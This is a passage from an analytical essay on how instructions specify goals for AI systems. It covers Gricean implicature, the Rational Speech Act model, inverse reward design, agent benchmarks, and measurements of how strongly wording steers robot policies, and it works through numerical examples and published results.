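| Database queries | 36.0% | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| Charts | 19.9% | 20.6% | 32.0% |

The revised instructions came from a review of 600 earlier conversations on the same three sets of tasks, and they did better throughout.

Harmless ambiguity does not explain the rule's failure, because the readings in these tests called for different answers. More likely, the rule failed because eight guesses from one model show how consistently that model guesses, not whether competent readers would agree. If the model makes the same wrong guess eight times, the estimated entropy is zero. Even a good estimate may not be enough. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, but usually just answer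 it.

### Delegated choices

A traveller asks an assistant to get her to the airport by six, without saying which vehicle to use. If a taxi and a train would both arrive in time, either passes the only test of success in her instruction. The vehicle is a delegated choice, one that the user leaves open because any reasonable way of making it serves the goal. The foreman's goal was open in a different way, because the instruction has four possible tests of success and a plan can pass one and fail another.

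The wording of an instruction sometimes shows that the speaker is delegating a choice. In Smith and Lieberman's shop example, two devices fit a customer's request for "a Kindle Touch", and the word "a" shows that the clerk is free to choose either. Two devices also fit "the big one", but the customer who says this wants a particular device, so the clerk could hand over the wrong one.

Ross described the same difference with a factory watchman. Each night, either the gate must be closed or the dog must be loose. If the managers trust the watchman's judgement, they tell him to close the gate or turn the dog loose, and he chooses. If they don't, they tell him that he has one of these two duties each night and will find out later which one. In Ross's notation, where O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, the watchman's duty is O(*p* ∨ *q*) in the first case and O(*p*) ∨ O(*q*) in the second.

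Suppose a further message says not to turn the dog loose. The watchman who was waiting to hear which act was required can infer that he must close the gate. For the watchman trusted to choose, Ross argued, the message conflicts with the original instruction because it takes away that choice. Before any message arrives, the first watchman can be sure of doing his duty by both closing the gate and turning the dog loose.

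The foreman's "or" is also ambiguous. He may think that either the pump or the tank will do, or he may have forgotten which one the engineer asked for.

Dutta and colleagues define a user's intention as a set of preferences that together single out the solution the user wants. When a request has endlessly many possible interpretations, the set stays finite because it includes only what the user cares about. They leave the rest to the model, which may make any reasonable assumption. If the model asks their simulated user about something outside the set, the user replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment".

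However, these preferences vary between users who give the same instruction. Two travellers can type the same request for a ride to the airport, though only one of them may care about the fare. That traveller has left out a constraint, while the other has left the choice to the assistant, which can't tell the two cases apart from the request alone. Even the traveller who doesn't care about the fare has left the assistant only the reasonable options, which presumably don't include chartering a helicopter.

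## Interpretation: how words and context select a goal

A worker who hears an instruction with four possible meanings still has to choose one action. People in this position usually ask themselves why the speaker chose those words, and the answer often rules out some of the meanings. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have described this reasoning precisely enough to quantify it, which helps separate what the words contribute to a goal from what the listener adds.

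### Grice and the cooperative speaker

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice imagined a stranded driver who tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol. The passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. He hasn't said that the garage is open or has petrol to sell, but his reply would be irrelevant if he thought it was closed or had none. The driver can therefore conclude that the garage is open, or at least may be. Grice called this kind of conclusion a conversational implicature.

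The driver's reasoning depends on what Grice called the cooperative principle, that people contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He grouped its maxims under four headings. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner).

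Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He admitted that this was too narrow and that the scheme also had to cover "influencing or directing the actions of others". Some of his own illustrations come close to covering this. If someone is helping him mend a car and he needs four screws, he expects them to hand him four, rather than two or six. An instruction can likewise leave the number to context. Someone who asks for "the screws" while holding a number plate with four empty holes has asked for four.

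According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and general background knowledge. The hearer also relies on both people having all this available and knowing that they do. A language model and its user may not share this information. The model's harness can give it files that the user has forgotten, and the user may be looking at a room that the model can't see.

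A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. In a version of the petrol example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), the passer-by adds that he doesn't know whether the garage is open, so the driver can no longer infer from his remark that it is. An implicature can also be indefinite. Asked about a friend who works in a bank, one of Grice's speakers replies that the friend hasn't been to prison yet. He may be hinting that the friend is easily tempted, or that the friend's colleagues are treacherous. Grice thought that when several explanations could make sense of a remark, the speaker has implied only that one or another of them holds. Reasoning about the speaker can therefore narrow the readings of an instruction without reducing them to one.

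Linguists and philosophers still argue about how much interpretation depends on reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernie LePore and Matthew Stone hold that linguistic rules govern most of what Grice attributed to reasoning, while François Recanati gives reasoning a larger role than most people recognise. If LePore and Stone are right, sentences determine more of a goal than they seem to, leaving less for listeners to add.

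### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's maxims indicate which interpretation a listener will favor but not how strongly. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, replaced them with a calculation now known as the Rational Speech Act model. In this model, a listener imagines a speaker choosing words to inform someone who takes them literally, then works backwards from the words to what the speaker meant.

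*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets out the model in three steps. Its version concerns states of the world, but it works equally well for goals. Let *s* be a possible goal and *u* something the speaker could say, and let *m*(*u*, *s*) be 1 if the literal meaning of *u* fits *s* and 0 if it doesn't. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

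The literal listener keeps every goal that fits the words:

*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*₀(*s*) × *m*(*u*, *s*)

The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right goal, and avoids costly ones:

*S*(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × [log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

The pragmatic listener asks which goal would best explain the speaker's choice:

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) × *S*(*u* | *s*)

*C*(*u*) is a penalty on the utterance, such as its length. The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best words. The prior, *P*(*s*), is the probability the listener gave each goal before hearing anything. The literal listener's own prior, *P*₀, usually gives every goal the same probability.

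A helper hears "Clear the table". The speaker may want only the dishes removed, or everything, including the flowers and a pile of post. She could also have said "Clear everything off the table", which fits only the second goal. This example assumes that neither phrase takes any effort to say and that α is 1.

| Step | Dishes | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "Clear the table" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
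| Literal listener hears "Clear everything off the table" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that a speaker with this goal says "Clear the table" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "Clear the table", with an even prior | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "Clear the table", with a prior of 0.9 for everything | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A speaker who wants only the dishes removed always uses the short phrase, because it is the only one that fits. A speaker who wants everything removed gives the short phrase a weight of 1/2 and the long one a weight of 1, so she uses the short one a third of the time. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, then after hearing the short phrase the odds are 3 to 1 that the speaker wants only the dishes removed, a probability of 3/4.

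Now suppose the helper has just watched the speaker carry in a tin of varnish, and thinks it 90% likely that she wants the table bare. The dishes get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and everything gets 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so the probability of the dishes falls to 1/4. Only the prior has changed, since the speaker used the same words and the helper makes the same assumptions about how she chooses them. The more likely goal switches from the dishes to everything when the prior for everything passes 3/4.

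The words still affected this helper, lowering the probability it gave to "everything" from 0.9 to 0.75. Scontras and colleagues suggest that an utterance "pragmatically conveys" whatever it makes more likely than its literal meaning alone would. By that definition, "Clear the table" conveys the goal of removing the dishes even to a helper who goes on to remove everything.

Other settings also change the result. If α is 3, a speaker who wants everything removed uses the short phrase only one time in nine, which offsets the 0.9 prior and makes the two readings equally probable. If α is 4, the dishes are again the more probable reading. If the longer phrase has a cost of log 2, an even prior gives the dishes a probability of 2/3 rather than 3/4. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) gives the literal listener the same prior as the pragmatic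 listener. With that change, the helper who saw the varnish would give the dishes a probability of 0.19 rather than 0.25.

The result is most sensitive to the list of things the speaker could have said. If the list also includes "Take the dishes away", which fits only the dishes, each speaker has an exact phrase available and uses "Clear the table" a third of the time, so an even prior gives odds of 1 to 1. The earlier preference for the dishes came entirely from omitting that phrase.

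The model nevertheless predicts people well when the list is short and everyone knows it. Frank and Goodman showed people sets of three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object the speaker meant by a word the group didn't know, which measured the prior. A third group heard the actual word and bet on the object. The prior alone hardly predicted the third group's bets, with a correlation of 0.19. Combining it with the model of the speaker raised the correlation to 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

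Nobody has such a list for ordinary instructions. Real speakers also differ from the model's. Goodman and Frank note that helpful people often say more than they need to, perhaps because they doubt that the listener will draw the inference, and that speakers can be egocentric and error-prone. They describe the model as capturing listeners' assumptions about speakers, which may be optimistic.

### Counting what the words supply

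Frank and Goodman measured how informative a word is by how much it reduces uncertainty about which object the speaker means. The same measure can show how much of a goal comes from the instruction. Suppose a household robot could have eight possible goals, all equally likely. Identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. "Clear the table" rules out the laundry and five other jobs and leaves two goals, removing only the dishes and removing everything. The instruction supplies 2 bits, and the interpreter has to supply the third.

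More generally, let *p* be the prior probability of the goal that the system ends up with, and let *q* be the total prior probability of all the goals that the words leave open. Then

log₂(1/*p*) = log₂(1/*q*) + log₂(*q*/*p*).

The left side is the information needed to single out the goal. On the right, the words supply log₂(1/*q*) and the interpreter supplies log₂(*q*/*p*). (Entropy over readings, which the foreman's instruction illustrated, is the average of the interpreter's part.)

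These figures depend on the starting distribution over goals. If the robot works in a restaurant, the two table jobs might account for half of all requests, a quarter each. The goal then takes 2 bits, and the words supply only 1 of them. If the robot had 1,024 equally likely goals, the same words would supply 9 bits out of 10. The interpreter's share can also change. If the user is nine times as likely to mean everything as to mean the dishes, choosing everything takes only about 0.15 bits, while choosing the dishes takes about 3.3. A claim that the user supplied two-thirds of the goal therefore means little unless we know which goals were possible and how likely each one was.

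How much of the information to credit to the words is also debatable. With an even prior, the pragmatic listener assigns the dishes a probability of 3/4, which leaves an average of 0.81 bits to supply rather than 1. The listener gets the other 0.19 bits from the fact that the speaker didn't use the longer phrase. That information came from the speaker if she avoided the phrase because she wanted only the dishes removed, but from the listener's model of her if the phrase never occurred to her.

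The bit that the interpreter supplies may still match what the speaker wants. When the words leave two goals open, a helper who noticed the varnish has evidence about which one the speaker wants, while a helper who tosses a coin will be wrong half the time. Both supply one bit, so counting bits measures how much the words left undecided but not how well the interpreter decided it. Whether the interpreter's contribution ever amounts to a goal of the system's own is a separate question.

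### Written goals as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that formal goals also need interpretation of this sort. They imagine Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass, and who writes its reward function with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot then meets lava, to which the reward function assigns an arbitrary value. If the robot simply maximises the reward, it may drive into the lava.

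Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the robot treat the reward function as evidence of what Alice wanted, and interpret it in the context in which she wrote it. Let *v* be the weights she wrote for features such as grass, *w* the weights she would have wanted, and *M* the environment she had in mind. Let *φ* be the average amount of each feature that the robot would encounter in *M* if it followed *v*. The probability that she would write *v* is then

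*P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *w*·*φ*),

where *w*·*φ* is how well the robot would do by her real standards, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot reasons backwards with Bayes' rule:

*P*(*w* | *v*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*v* | *w*, *M*) × *P*(*w*).

These formulas have the same structure as those for the speaker and the pragmatic listener, and the researchers made the comparison themselves, with the designer as the speaker. Since *M* contains no lava, a reward function that ignores lava works equally well there whatever Alice thinks of lava. The robot therefore remains as uncertain about her view of lava as it was before it read what she wrote. In their simulated world, a robot that combined this inference with cautious planning went around the lava. It needed the caution because the inference alone leaves open the possibility that Alice likes lava.

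In the table example, when the speaker doesn't say "everything", the helper takes that as evidence that she doesn't mean it. But when Alice doesn't mention lava, the robot draws no conclusion, because mentioning it would have made no difference in the environment she had in mind. The same method produces both results. To interpret an omission, a listener therefore needs some idea of what the speaker was considering. A user who says "Clear the table" without having noticed a cat asleep on it has not asked for the cat to be moved or left there.

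The method takes a lot of computation. To judge how informative Alice's choice was, the robot has to work out how well it would have done under the other reward functions she could have written, which means solving a separate planning problem for each. The researchers approximated the answer from a sample. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), kept the assumption that designers choose rewards that work well in the training environment. It required only that the robot have a prior over the true rewards and be able to update it.

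Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, applied similar reasoning to sentences. In one example, a person asks a robot, "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. The robot assumes that the person has a goal and a joint plan for the two of them to achieve it, and that both the request and the person's own movements come from that plan. It infers which goals and plans would explain the request and movements, then acts to keep the expected effort of reaching the goal low. It therefore picks up the red key that fits the plan, whereas a robot that took the request literally might pick up any red key. The researchers used an approximation because an exact solution would be intractable in general and might require assuming that people are more strategic than they are.

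### Dropping an inference that fails

Designers build these models with separate parts for literal meaning and for inference about the speaker. A language model is not designed with that division, so if it distinguishes what a user said from what the user probably meant, it learned to do so from text. Cancellation can test whether it makes this distinction, because a listener who knows the difference can stop drawing an inference that keeps failing and still trust the literal words.

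Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, ran such a test with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models built structures from coloured blocks on a grid, following written instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out the colour or number of some blocks. An instruction might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them. Most people assume the two blocks should also be blue. This kind of inference was always correct with Pia, but with Lisa it was correct in only 4 of the 12 cases. After each structure, the model saw what the speaker had wanted.

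In one experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In another, they could ask one question about each instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question.

Under these scores, asking is worth 5 points if the answer guarantees a correct structure. A guess with probability *p* of being right is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average, so guessing beats asking only if *p* is above 3/4. A builder who has learned how each speaker gives instructions should therefore never question Pia and should question Lisa whenever she leaves something out.

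| Model | Kept the inference with Pia | Kept the inference with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The columns on keeping the inference come from the confidence experiment. The number of questions, averaged over each speaker's 20 instructions, and the overall accuracy come from the other experiment.

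GPT-5.1 and Gemini partly dropped the inference with Lisa, but Claude didn't. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 also rated its confidence 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, while the difference was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. All three remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they didn't simply decide that she was unreliable. This is decent evidence that at least GPT-5.1 and Gemini distinguish literal content from inference to some degree.

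But a builder that drops the inference still doesn't know which colour to use. When the models dropped it, they mostly guessed a colour or a height. Asking was the better option, but none of them asked in a way that took proper account of the speaker. GPT-5.1 asked almost nothing, and it did worse than a builder that always drew the inference and made no other mistakes, which would have got 32 of the 40 structures right (80%). Gemini asked Pia about nearly every omission, even though her answers always matched what it could have inferred, which was evidence that it could stop asking her.

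People adjusted to the speaker better than the models did, though under different conditions. Participants could type questions, but nobody answered them. Half of the sample (40 people) asked at least one question, and this group asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. The gap between people's confidence in Lisa's complete instructions and in her incomplete ones was also larger than any model's.

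When the researchers asked the models to compare the speakers, all three preferred Pia's instructions. The models had detected a real difference but wrongly attributed it to Lisa leaving out more information, when both speakers left out the same amount. The instructions were short and tightly controlled, so the results may not carry over to longer conversations, where a user's habits are harder to spot but there is more evidence about them.

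### Information in the environment

Sometimes a file or a message settles what to do when neither the words nor the speaker's habits do. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use simulated apps for everyday tasks such as email, shopping and payments. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that orders the whole cart without looking buys those as well.

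Jiang and colleagues treat this as a case where the instruction doesn't make clear which items the user means. That seems unfair to the user, because a competent speaker would be unlikely to take "the items on the checklist" to include whatever else was in the cart. The agent knew the goal but was mistaken about the state of the world.

In another of their examples, the environment supplies part of the goal. A friend has texted the user for film recommendations, and the user tells the agent to reply with titles from a note, "as per their request". The note lists four films. The friend's message, which the agent has to look up, asks for films by David Fincher, and two of the four are his. There are 16 ways to choose a set from four films, so the choice would take 4 bits if all were equally likely. An agent that reads the friend's message gets all 4 bits from it and adds none of its own.

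Agents often fail to look for the information they need. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify the causes of 30 failed runs by an agent based on GPT-5-mini. In 11 runs the agent had acted without getting the information it needed, and in 10 it had the information but overlooked it. One agent was asked to delete a payment card from all the user's apps, but it deleted the card from only one and assumed that no other app had stored it.

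ACCORD changes the harness rather than the model. It adds instructions to explore before acting and to inspect content rather than guess at it. Whenever the agent proposes a change, such as placing an order, a second, read-only agent pauses the action and checks it against the history and the current state of the apps. The second agent then either approves the action or gives the first agent more to look at.

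| Model | Normal tasks, standard agent | Normal tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, standard agent | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

With GPT-5-mini, the extra instructions alone raised the share of harder tasks completed to 60.4%, which was most of the improvement on those tasks. The second agent added only 2.2 points there, but 6 points on the normal tasks. Having GPT-5-mini criticise and revise its own proposed actions slightly lowered the completion rates, to 60.1% on the normal tasks and 40.1% on the harder ones. In those runs the model often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions it had made about the apps.

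Looking things up helps only if the apps contain the answer. ACCORD's second agent is instructed to approve an action when its observations don't settle whether the action is correct. So if the user's wishes aren't recorded anywhere, the first agent's guess goes ahead.

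## Effective range: which goals a user can actually set

A system can accept any sentence, as the argument for maximal generality requires, and still let its user set very few goals. Its effective range is the set of goals that its interpretation function returns for at least one instruction and context, and that its search then pursues. If the function never returns a particular goal, the user cannot make the system pursue it by rewording the instruction.

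The context alone can also change the goal. A robot might wash up whenever it is in a kitchen and make the bed whenever it is in a bedroom, whatever anyone says to it. Its effective range contains two goals, but nobody can choose between them by talking to it. To find out how much control the user's words give, we have to hold the context fixed and vary only the instruction.

### A thermostat, a panel and a hash

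Suppose a thermostat has a chat window that accepts any sentence, from "make it warmer" to "book me a flight to Lisbon", but it holds the room at 20 degrees whatever the user types. Suppose also that a panel has eight buttons, each of which starts a different job. The panel's user can set eight goals without typing a sentence, while the thermostat's user can set only one.

Channel capacity, a quantity from information theory, puts a number on this difference. It is the most information that a system's input can carry to its output. Let *U* be the instruction and *O* the outcome. The information that the instruction carries about the outcome is

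*I*(*U*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *U*),

where *H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the instruction, and *H*(*O* | *U*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The capacity is the largest value of *I*(*U*; *O*) that any way of choosing instructions can produce.

The thermostat's outcome is certain from the start, so both terms are zero and its capacity is 0 bits. If someone presses the panel's buttons equally often, the outcome has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which one they pressed removes all of it. The panel's capacity is therefore 3 bits.

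Capacity also falls if the panel is unreliable. Suppose each button starts the right job nine times in ten and otherwise starts one of the other seven at random. About 0.75 bits of uncertainty then remain after each press, which leaves a capacity of 2.25 bits, slightly less than that of a reliable panel with five buttons.

A third system uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number with no obvious relation to its meaning. Here the number is between 1 and 1,024, and the system pursues the goal with that number on its list. The same sentence always sets the same goal, and there are enough sentences to reach every goal on the list, so the capacity is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. But sentences that mean the same thing can set unrelated goals, so "call a taxi" might start the dishwasher while "call a cab" might delete the user's photographs.

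Measuring capacity won't reveal this problem, because capacity doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which instruction. If someone swaps the labels on the panel, its capacity is still 3 bits. Faithfulness, the agreement between the goal a system pursues and the goal the user meant, depends on the pairing. To measure it, we need to know what the user meant as well as what they typed and what happened.

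| System | Goals the user can set | Capacity | Same goal every time? | Is it the goal the user meant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 bits | Yes | Only if they wanted 20 degrees |
| Panel | 8 | 3 bits | Yes | Yes, if they wanted one of the eight jobs |
| Hash | 1,024 | 10 bits | Yes | About once in 1,024 requests |

All three systems are perfectly repeatable, so repeatability is no evidence of range or faithfulness. Determinacy doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because "call a taxi" has one obvious reading and the hash system ignores it. Another system might interpret every clear request correctly but choose at random whenever a request has two admissible readings. It would have a wide range and usually be faithful, but it wouldn't be perfectly repeatable. Range, determinacy and faithfulness therefore need separate measurements.

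A user who had the hash system's full list of which sentence sets which goal could reliably set any of the 1,024 goals. For that user, the system would work like a large panel with strange labels. So how much of a system's range a person can use depends partly on what they know about the system.

### Robots that do the usual job

Some real robots behave rather like the thermostat. They run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, which includes four suites of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. After training on demonstrations of these tasks, several models complete more than 90% of them.

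*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models under seven kinds of change. Rewriting the instructions lowered their success rate by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. The drop may have been relatively small because the models paid little attention to the instructions, not because they understood English well. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the Object suite. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", its success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original job.

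In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction about salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot arm still reached for the salad dressing. They also reported that success fell from over 90% to 0% under some changes. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) correct that figure in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They explain that in the tests with a changed task, the benchmark's released code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new task. With this fixed, the model π0.5 scored 53% on the changed tasks in the Spatial suite, 11% in Object, 21% in Goal and 17% in Long. If the nonsense instruction went through the same code, the robot may never have received it.

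The corrected scores are still low, even though the changed tasks were feasible. On the Object suite, a scripted program that knew where everything was completed 90 of 100. Other papers that use the benchmark report a similar gap. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports 96.8% on reworded tasks and 5.0% on changed ones, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports 93% and 21%. Unless a paper's tests also used fixed code, neither of its figures shows how the robot responds to new words.

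Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They first removed the instructions from the ordinary LIBERO tasks. Then they kept LIBERO's scenes but asked for a different, feasible task, and recorded whether the robot did the new task or the one it had learned for that scene.

| Model | Ordinary jobs, with instruction | Ordinary jobs, no instruction | New request: did the new job | New request: did the old job |
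|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some of the new jobs were harder because they involved objects absent from this training, but that difficulty doesn't explain why the robots so often completed the old job instead. When Fang and colleagues removed the old job's object from one set of scenes, average success on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%.

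LIBERO hardly requires a robot to use language, because the scene usually gives the job away. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure this with "scene entropy", the average uncertainty about the job that remains once the robot has seen the scene:

*H*(*T* | *S*) = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₜ *p*(*t* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *s*),

where *s* is a scene and *t* a job. LIBERO has a scene entropy of 0.880 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the Goal suite, whose ten jobs share one scene and which contributes ¼ × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.83 bits. This fits what happened when Fang and colleagues removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 10% on the Goal suite but still managed at least 83% on each of the others. (Fei and colleagues reported the large drop on the Long suite instead, which is harder to explain.)

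Guo and colleagues built a benchmark with a scene entropy of 3.782 bits by demonstrating up to 16 different tasks in the same scene. They scored whether a robot chose the right task separately from whether it completed it. After training on these scenes, π0.5 averaged 55.7% on choosing the task with instructions and 12.3% without them, so it had learned to use language when the scene alone didn't show which task to do.

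π0.5 had not learned to use language very flexibly, though. Averaged over the four groups of scenes, it chose the right job about 92% of the time in familiar conditions, but only 56% when objects swapped places, 39% when instructions combined familiar words in new ways, and 36% when both changed. Its overall score for carrying out the jobs was only 2.7 points below its score for choosing them, so most of its failures happened because it failed to choose the right job.

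### When the words select the wrong goal

An instruction can also strongly affect where a robot reaches without getting the user the requested object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept a scene the same, asked for a different object and recorded where the gripper first closed. Three of the six models went to the place they had learned for that scene. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood during training, even though something else was there now.

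In π0.5, an instruction affects the arm's movements through two routes, which can conflict. One goes through the part of the model that processes the image and helps it find the named object, and the other goes directly from the words to the movements. Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object in 200 trials, and the unmodified model reached it in 29. The model never reached it when they blocked the image route, but reached it 64 times when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference because the object was still where the model had learned to reach.

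Chen and colleagues describe an idealised version of this behaviour as a lookup. Let *ℓ* be the new instruction and *ℓⱼ* the instruction for the *j*th job the robot has learned. The robot picks the job

*k*(*ℓ*) = the *j* that minimises *d*(*f*(*ℓ*), *f*(*ℓⱼ*)),

where *f* turns an instruction into the model's internal representation and *d* measures the distance between two representations. The robot then does whatever it learned to do for the closest instruction.

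A lookup sends "call a taxi" and "call a cab" to the same goal, whereas a hash sends them to unrelated ones. A robot that uses a lookup therefore handles paraphrases well and can seem to understand English until someone asks for something new. In 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes, π0.5 repeated the original job in 52%, did another job it had learned in 15%, and did what the change required, or nearly did, in 27%. Real models also use their cameras, so they are not pure lookups. In nine trials, the researchers put the wrong object in the usual place and then moved it 10 cm, and the arm followed it to its new position every time.

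A colour test in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) comes even closer to a panel with swapped labels. The model GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly between top and bottom 100% of the time, but between red and blue only 5% of the time. It had learned to move down on reading "red", wherever the red object was. Guessing would have given 50%. If the errors were equally common for both colours, the instruction carried

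1 − *H*(0.05) ≈ 0.71 bits,

exactly as much as if the robot had been right 95% of the time. A user who spotted the pattern could have got the red object by asking for the blue one.

### Which robots do better

These failures come largely from training data. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found fewer than 2% of instructions in robot training sets to be linguistically unique. If an instruction always goes with the same movement, a robot can learn the movement without learning what the words refer to. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on the same instructions in several layouts that called for different movements. With objects in new positions, it succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 3 for an arm trained on the same number of demonstrations in a single layout. But a robot trained this way learns only the distinctions in its data. In simulation, their improved model still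 picked up a bowl when asked for another object, because every instruction in that suite had named the same black bowl.

Researchers can also strengthen the effect of an instruction without retraining the model. Fang and colleagues compare the movements proposed with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. Their best version, which uses a separately trained vision-only model for the comparison, raised π0.5's success on new requests from 13.2% to 21.7%. Zhang and colleagues amplify the image route and suppress the direct one. This raised the share of trials in which π0.5 reached a moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, which suggests that the model was often already able to find the object.

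Some newer models seem to do better from the start. Guo, Yan and colleagues (*Video Prediction Policy 2*, 2026) trained a model to predict a video of the requested job and then move accordingly. On a real robot, without practice on the specific tasks, it succeeded 58.5% of the time, against 40.0% for a version of π0.5 trained on the same data. They also report 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO, against 11.0% for the best rival they list. However, the corrected scores for π0.5 average about 26% across moved objects and changed tasks, so the real lead may be smaller. Physical Intelligence, which makes the π models, trained its latest one on more detailed instructions and on images of intermediate goals. The company reports that this model follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026), though an independent test would be more convincing.

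Most of the weaker results concern models trained on a few dozen tasks. They show that a system can accept language without being steered by it, but they provide little evidence about how many goals a large language model can pursue.

### Outputs that some prompt can reach

In control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of states that some input can produce. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava et al., 2023) applies this idea to language models. Given some starting text, an output is reachable if some prompt makes the model produce it. Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikitext, a standard collection of text, and looked for prompts that would make a model produce the token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. A prompt of at most ten tokens could do this more than 97% of the time.

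This early result concerns single tokens rather than goals. It also counts any prompt that works, even if a person who wanted that output wouldn't think to type it. A system can therefore have a large reachable set and poor faithfulness, as the hash system does. The reachable set describes what someone could get from a model by searching for the right words, but most users simply ask for what they want.

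Bhargava and colleagues also point out that a low-probability output may still be reachable. Making an output unlikely may therefore not be enough for a developer who wants to prevent users from getting it.

### Deliberate limits

A designer may intend the effective range to be narrow. An assistant that refuses to plan a burglary may have a search that could plan one very well, and a hotel may want a thermostat that guests can't adjust. So a narrow range is not, by itself, evidence of a weak search. But even an intended limit counts against the argument for maximal generality, because the interface would let users set more goals without it.

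How a system responds to a request for a goal outside its range also matters. A thermostat that displays "20 degrees only" can pursue no more goals than one that displays nothing, but its user knows to open a window. The robots in these experiments gave no such warning. A sensible default might explain why a robot does its usual job when the instruction is blank, but not why it does that job after someone has asked for a different one.

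Nor were the robots always unable to do what the user asked. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, tested three models that could each complete more than 90% of the jobs in LIBERO's Goal suite. When the instruction changed partway through a job, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new one about 25% of the time, MolmoAct 30% and π0.5 40%. An arm halfway through one job may be in a position from which it has never practised another, so part of the problem is skill. To find the moments when the model is ignoring the user, the researchers estimate

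*I*(*A*; *L* | *S*),

the information that the instruction *L* carries about the action *A* once the state *S* is known. Where the estimate was low, they added training examples of switching to a different job. In a real kitchen, this made the robot 2.2 times as steerable as one trained only on ordinary demonstrations.

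## Does expressiveness cost determinacy?

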